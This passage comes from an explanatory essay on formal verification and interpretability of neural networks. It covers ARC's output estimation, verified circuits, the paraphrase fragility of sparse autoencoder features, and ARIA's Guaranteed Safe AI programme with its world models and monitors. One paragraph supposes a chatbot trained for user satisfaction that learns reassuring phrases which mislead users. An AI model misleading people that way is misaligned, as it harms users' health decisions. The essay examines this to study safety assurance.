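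The presumption can be wrong, as the example network shows. Suppose we want the average of $y^2$ when $x$ is uniform on [−1, 1]. Each hidden unit has an average of 1/4 and an average square of 1/6. If the units were independent, the average of $y^2 = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + 2h_1h_2$ would be

$$\tfrac16 + \tfrac16 + 2 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 \approx 0.46.$$

The true value is 1/3. Adding the argument that the units are never both active removes the last term and makes the estimate exact, but the first calculation gave no sign that it was more than a third too high. Unlike a bound, which a further proof can only tighten, an estimate can move in either direction when an argument is added. Someone could also build a network with a dependence that no available argument covers.

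The rules for a good estimator are also unsettled. One natural requirement is that its errors be unpredictable. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* considers and rejects one way to make this requirement precise, and leaves the question open.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors developed the idea, has since set itself the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the Center's conjecture that, for any quantity sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. In the Center's *Competing with sampling*, the "explanation" that the algorithm takes as input may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

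The latest result is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary feed-forward network, for normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them. They describe the values at each layer by their averages, covariances and, if more precision is needed, higher *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. They then work out how each layer changes these numbers.

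For a network of width $n$, sampling to an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the new method needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total, which is fewer by a factor of $n$, apart from constants. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, it beat sampling over seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grows as the event becomes rarer, and sampling does worst on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan behind this work, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

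All these networks have random weights. The theorem bounds the average error over random networks of a fixed depth, so the error on a particular network could be much larger. It also assumes polynomial activations, although the experiments used ReLUs. The Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the remaining steps would cover training. Those steps seem harder to me, because training creates the kind of dependence that an estimator treats as absent by default.

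 The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* itself calls the result an early step, and only part of the base case.

### Circuits that provably match the network

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. To test one, they fix everything outside the circuit to constant values, which they call *patching*, and compare the outputs on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with proofs over continuous regions. They define two kinds of robustness:

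- A circuit is *input-robust* if its output stays within $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in a region, with the rest of the network fixed to given constants.
- A circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on certain reference inputs stays within $\delta$ of the full network's, whatever values the rest of the network takes as its own input varies over a region.

In the example network, suppose the circuit is $h_1$ and $h_2$ is patched with 0. The circuit gives the same output as the network for every $x$ from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is input-robust there for any $\delta$. If $x$ is fixed at 0.6 and $h_2$ is instead patched with any value it can reach for inputs from −1 to 1, the circuit's output ranges from 0.6 to 1.6, so it is patching-robust only if $\delta$ is at least 1.

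To check these properties, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and run the verifier α,β-CROWN on it, much as other researchers do for properties that compare two runs. Hadad and colleagues start from the full network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the property.

They tested this on four kinds of image network. The components were single units for handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns, for the others. The comparison method removes components in the same way but checks only sampled inputs. These are the results for input robustness, averaged over 100 circuits per dataset:

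| Images | Robust circuits, by sampling | Circuit size, by sampling | Circuit size, with proof | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway images | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits are robust because the method accepts only robust circuits. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling, but sampling takes less than a second. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary patching passed the test for patching robustness.

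A circuit should also be small, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the XOR of six Boolean components: the input $x_2$, two copies of the input $x_1$, two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the constant 0. Each pair of copies cancels, so the network returns $x_2$.

The component $x_2$ and the two copies of $x_1$ form a correct circuit. Removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a correct circuit containing only $x_2$. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop before finding the smaller circuit.

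This happens because adding a component can break a correct circuit, as adding one $x_1$ to $x_2$ does. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding a component cannot break a correct circuit if the circuit must satisfy both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of reachable values inside the network is also reachable. Under these conditions, the simple search finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. That circuit may not be the smallest possible, and finding the smallest takes a slower search.

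None of these proofs establishes what a circuit does. If a person describes a set of 19 filters as a "wheel detector", the verifier cannot check that label. Hadad and colleagues' method also depends on verifiers for image networks, and they did not test language models.

### Replacement networks under paraphrase

In a large language model, a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers often interpret a more readable *replacement network* instead. A *sparse autoencoder* reproduces the values at one point in the model, and a *transcoder* imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers. Both use a wide hidden layer in which only a few units, called *features*, are active at once. Another language model gives each feature a label such as "mold growth". These labels describe the original model only to the extent that the replacement matches it.

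Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this requirement exact. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be a set of possible values at layer $k$. A sparse autoencoder is *δ-equivalent* to the model on $\mathcal{H}_k$ if

$$\forall H \in \mathcal{H}_k: \quad \lVert H - \text{SAE}_k(H) \rVert_\infty \le \delta,$$

so that no coordinate of its reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the condition is $\lVert \text{MLP}_k(H) - \text{TC}_k(H) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$, where $\text{MLP}_k$ is the layer it imitates.

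Before proving anything, they measured how easily the features change. They took sentences from Wikipedia and paraphrased them by replacing one word with a synonym (minor), replacing all the content words before a target word (medium), or having a language model rewrite the sentence (major). The overlap between two sets of 20 features is the number they share divided by the number of distinct features in both, so sharing 10 of 20 gives 0.33. These are averages over all layers:

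| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

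In GPT-2's worst layer, the autoencoder's overlap fell to 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 for major ones, where about two of the 20 features remained.

These figures may overstate how fragile the features are on real text. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's internal values for the paraphrases, drew the smallest box around them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. Such a point need not correspond to any sentence, so the embedding gap affects these results too. Their main example is a request about how to "culture a sample", which they paraphrase by changing only "someone" to "somebody". At a point the search found in the box, features related to biology disappear, and a safety auditor might miss the danger. The features do not disappear at the paraphrase itself.

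The proofs use the same boxes, and use zonotopes to enclose the difference between the replacement and the model. For GPT-2, the verified error grows in later layers. The errors found by direct search also grow, so loose enclosures are not the only cause of the growth.

Ladner and Althoff then trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder further, with a loss that penalises the size of the enclosed error. The median verified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features on an unchanged sentence fell from 74 to 14. But the remaining bound is about 50, while the boxes typically extend only about 0.7 from their centre, so the bound is still far too loose to show that the autoencoder matches the model. The training also loosened the bound near the original sentence, raising the median from 11 to 30 in boxes with a radius of only 0.01.

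Even after this training, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box. It certifies a feature if fewer than 20 others could reach the lowest value that feature can have. This count assumes that all the other features can reach their highest values at once, so the true number that stay in the top 20 may be higher.

Some of the change may also come from the model. GPT-2's next-token prediction changes on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should change in those cases too. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the low overlap to this. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the prediction stays the same on the other 79%, and a model can process a sentence differently and still choose the same next word.

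Each proof covers a single layer. The box at layer 6 contains the values that the sampled paraphrases produced there, but no proof shows that every other paraphrase stays inside it. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and checking that all possible outputs of one block fit inside the box assumed for the next. For now the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would be harder to verify, and enlarging one can require enlarging the later ones too.

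## Specifications about effects on the world

Even a complete explanation of a network covers only what the network computes, and whether an output is acceptable can depend on facts outside it. Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, what to take for a headache, and both get the answer "ibuprofen". One is healthy, but the other takes blood thinners, didn't mention it, and could start to bleed. Because the texts are identical, an oracle that takes only the text as input must judge both answers the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

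To tell the two cases apart, a specification has to refer to what happens after the answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes this distinction between properties of outputs and outcomes, and argues that many safety requirements concern outcomes.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a proposed family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

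In the formal version, a policy $\pi$ chooses each action from the past observations and actions. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The specification gives each pair a value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, for instance the highest probability of a crash that the model allows. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and a typical guarantee is

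$$\psi(\pi, m) \le 10^{-4}.$$

This is the familiar question of whether a system satisfies a property in an environment, with $m$ as the environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that the architecture is new. But they demand an unusual amount of $m$. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, since a model that leaves out ice, for example, gives no guarantee for icy roads. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution.

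They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples here are for a car that keeps to its lane:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Learned equations of motion, compared with textbook ones |
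| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Equations of motion that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Tyre equations with proven error limits |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | "The steering command never exceeds 10 degrees" |

The level 5 example is an ordinary property of outputs. It needs no assumptions about the world, but a car can satisfy it and still leave the road.

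The definition of "guaranteed" also covers more than proof. It admits an estimate that is certain to approach the right value only as computing time grows without limit, so a calculation stopped after a day may not give a valid bound. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that strong guarantees need either a known limit on the remaining error or a sound bound on the probability of failure.

### Which harms count

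A specification about harm needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example in the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. With slightly simplified notation, it is

$$P_\omega\bigl(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v, M_{\text{AI}}(\omega)) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v, M_{\text{nothing}}(\omega))\bigr) < 10^{-4}.$$

Here $\omega$ specifies every unknown, such as the weather, $M_{\text{AI}}(\omega)$ is the model's prediction if the AI controller acts, and $M_{\text{nothing}}(\omega)$ is its prediction if the controller does nothing. The formula limits the probability that the controller's action harms some person $v$ who would otherwise have been fine.

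This formula leaves out the people the controller saves. Suppose that without a controller, a power cut would harm 100 people in 1% of cases. A controller prevents all of these power cuts, but in one case in 1,000 it cuts off one other person's medical equipment. The expected number of people harmed falls from 1 to 0.001, yet the controller violates the specification, because $10^{-3}$ is greater than $10^{-4}$. A controller that does nothing satisfies the specification, so an engineer would need a separate requirement for how well the controller does its job.

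Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another definition, under which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drug that leaves a patient at 0.3 has caused harm if another would have led to 0.6. A drug that leads to 0.7 has not caused harm, even if another would have led to 0.9, because 0.7 is above the default. What counts as harm therefore depends heavily on who sets the default, and the paper calls the definition only a starting point.

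### What the model has to combine

A world model for a delivery drone needs to represent at least three kinds of behavior. The drone's position changes continuously, according to differential equations. Gusts of wind are random, and we can estimate their distribution from weather records. A person on the ground may step left or right, and nobody has a sensible probability for that. To handle this last kind of uncertainty, often called *Knightian*, the model must allow every option and the specification must hold for each. Dalrymple's thesis argues that a language for world models must be able to express Knightian uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one.

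A specification language that combines chance with free choice has to record what each choice can depend on. Suppose the drone dodges left or right on a coin flip, the person also steps left or right, and they collide if they pick the same side. If the person chooses without seeing the drone's move, the probability of a collision is one half whatever they do, but if they see the move first, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

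Some mathematical combinations of chance and choice use the order of the steps to determine whether a choice may depend on a chance outcome. A choice written after a coin flip may then depend on the flip even if the two are unrelated, and swapping two unrelated lines of a program changes its meaning. Dalrymple's thesis calls this "very inconvenient". About a month later, *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) reported that researchers around the programme had found a combination in which the order of unrelated steps doesn't matter.

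According to the discussion report, the most critical feature is bounds on the probability that a system gets from one state to another. Interval Markov decision processes provide such bounds for finitely many cells, but ARIA also wants them for continuous and even infinite-dimensional systems.

Existing languages each handle part of this. Differential equations describe the drone's flight, Markov chains describe random events, and Petri nets describe processes that run in parallel and share resources. Separate models are not enough when the systems interact. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Engineers also use Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, and DTDL, a format for describing equipment and its connections. According to the discussion report, neither can adequately express probabilistic models or track their versions, let alone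 hold proofs about neural controllers.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists more than 20 theory projects. Three active ones deal directly with probabilistic specifications and their proofs:

- Pawel Sobocinski's *String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic* works on specification and modelling languages in which diagrams have an exact meaning.
- Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey's *Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML* concerns logic with quantities, which could help with the mismatch between yes-or-no and graded properties.
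- Mirco Giacobbe's *Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic* concerns a kind of proof for random systems. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. If it is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The £59 million programme began with a plan for "gatekeepers". AI systems would help experts write world models and would search for proofs. An autonomous system could act only after a simple, trusted program had checked its proof. Dalrymple hoped successful demonstrations would create an international consensus to use the most capable AI only in this way.

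Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), sets out a different plan:

| | First thesis, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical areas | Scaffolding, machine learning, applications | Tooling, applications |
| £18 million | Training specialised AI systems | More work on the tools |
| Strategic aim | Consensus on gatekeepers | A society more resilient to AI risks |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

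Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons: general AI systems improved faster than expected, and a timely consensus on gatekeepers became less likely. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to expect AI systems to gain many of the needed skills without ARIA's help. He thought it more likely than not that no team would win the main machine-learning award, so ARIA stopped the selection.

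His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. This is a sensible choice, but a firewall's environment is much easier to model than a clinical trial, because it consists mostly of network protocols and hardware, which people designed, and the things an attacker can do. Ammann points to an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. A working firewall would be useful, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital.

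Modelling human organisations takes fieldwork. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes there.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious AI risks involve bodies, minds and societies. They argue that nobody has equations that predict what a new virus does to a person, and that such equations would be useless without detailed data about that person's cells. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans without facts about human cells. The critics think engineers can prove things about rough approximations of the world over short periods, as they do for self-driving cars, but can't prove that a machine will never hurt anyone.

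Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being precise. To prove that a bridge will stand, an engineer needs an upper limit on the load, not a prediction of every lorry that will cross. This answers the claim that safety proofs require simulating every cell, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a limit that is both true and low enough to be useful. Confirming that a limit holds in the real world also requires measurement, because a proof can't establish it.

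Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a world model has only "moved" the problem, because somebody must still convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. The first ARIA thesis partly avoids this second difficulty by proposing to verify a network trained specifically to be easy to verify.

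Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the complaint about world models by arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a system that makes ten decisions a second, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this bound is 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. They suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again. That makes each proof easier, but the bound over 24 consecutive one-hour periods is still 42% unless the model improves in the meantime.

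They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs predictions good enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do, in a form that people can audit.

How hard it is to prove that DNA synthesis is safe depends on the exact claim. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a smaller goal, a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If the forbidden sequences are a fixed list, this is a property of outputs and much easier to prove. An intermediate option is a cautious model that could reject any sequence whose protein might help a virus enter a human cell. It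 would block some useful gene therapies and still miss a gene that makes a common bacterium resistant to antibiotics.

### A vehicle with known physics

The vehicle from the section on probability is a case where the method works. Its distance $x$ from the centre of the lane changes according to

$$x' = \tfrac12 |x| + w,$$

and it leaves the road when $|x|$ exceeds 1. This time the engineer doesn't know the distribution of the disturbance $w$, only that it always lies between −0.4 and 0.4. If $|x|$ is at most 0.8, then $|x'|$ is at most $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. A vehicle that starts within 0.8 of the centre therefore stays there for ever, whatever the wind does within its limits.

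The quantity $|x|$ is a simple example of a *Lyapunov function*, which falls whenever the system is outside its safe zone. Whenever $|x|$ is above 0.8, it is smaller at the next step. Ammann's thesis relies on certificates like this because they can be hard to find but are easy to check, so an untrusted AI system can find them.

The physics need not be exact either. If the true factor is an unknown number between 0 and 0.6 rather than ½, a vehicle on the road stays on it, since $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$.

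Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty has moved, but here engineers can deal with it. The proof depends on the limit of 0.4, which they can compare with wind measurements. The vehicle can also check the limit while driving by calculating $w$ from two successive positions. If $w$ exceeds 0.4, a monitor can switch to a backup controller that brakes.

The monitor can react too late, though. A gust of 0.5 pushes the vehicle at most 0.9 from the centre, which leaves time to brake, but a gust of 0.7 can force it off the road before the monitor has measured anything.

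### What a user comes to believe

The specification for the medical chatbot could instead be "at most 1% of users leave with a false belief about whether the medicine is safe for them". The state of the world would then have to include what people believe.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible reactions, without probabilities, which keeps the model understandable. If the set contains every reaction, a user may form a false belief after any message. The upper bound is then 100%, so no chatbot passes, even one that never answers.

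The engineer could use data to shrink the set. For example, a study might find that at most 0.5% of readers misunderstand medicine leaflets. But that figure applies only to those leaflets, and the chatbot writes new sentences. If its developers also train it to keep users satisfied, it may learn reassuring phrases that mislead far more people than the leaflets did. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a measure stops being reliable once a system optimises for it.

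The term "false belief" isn't easy to define either. "Nobody died in the trial" may be true and still mislead a reader who doesn't know that the trial had only twelve participants. A monitor also can't measure beliefs directly, as it can a position. The chatbot could quiz its users, but the quiz would affect what they believe, and many users would skip it.

An engineer can still verify a narrower property, such as that the answer always includes a warning about blood thinners. This warning would help the user in the headache example if they read it. But the property is only about the text, so the proof doesn't cover whether the user understood the warning.

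Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. The first ARIA thesis set aside entertainment, media, advertising and sales as areas where reliability matters less. Version 2.0 lists several dozen possible applications, from compilers to wastewater plants, but not a general-purpose chatbot.
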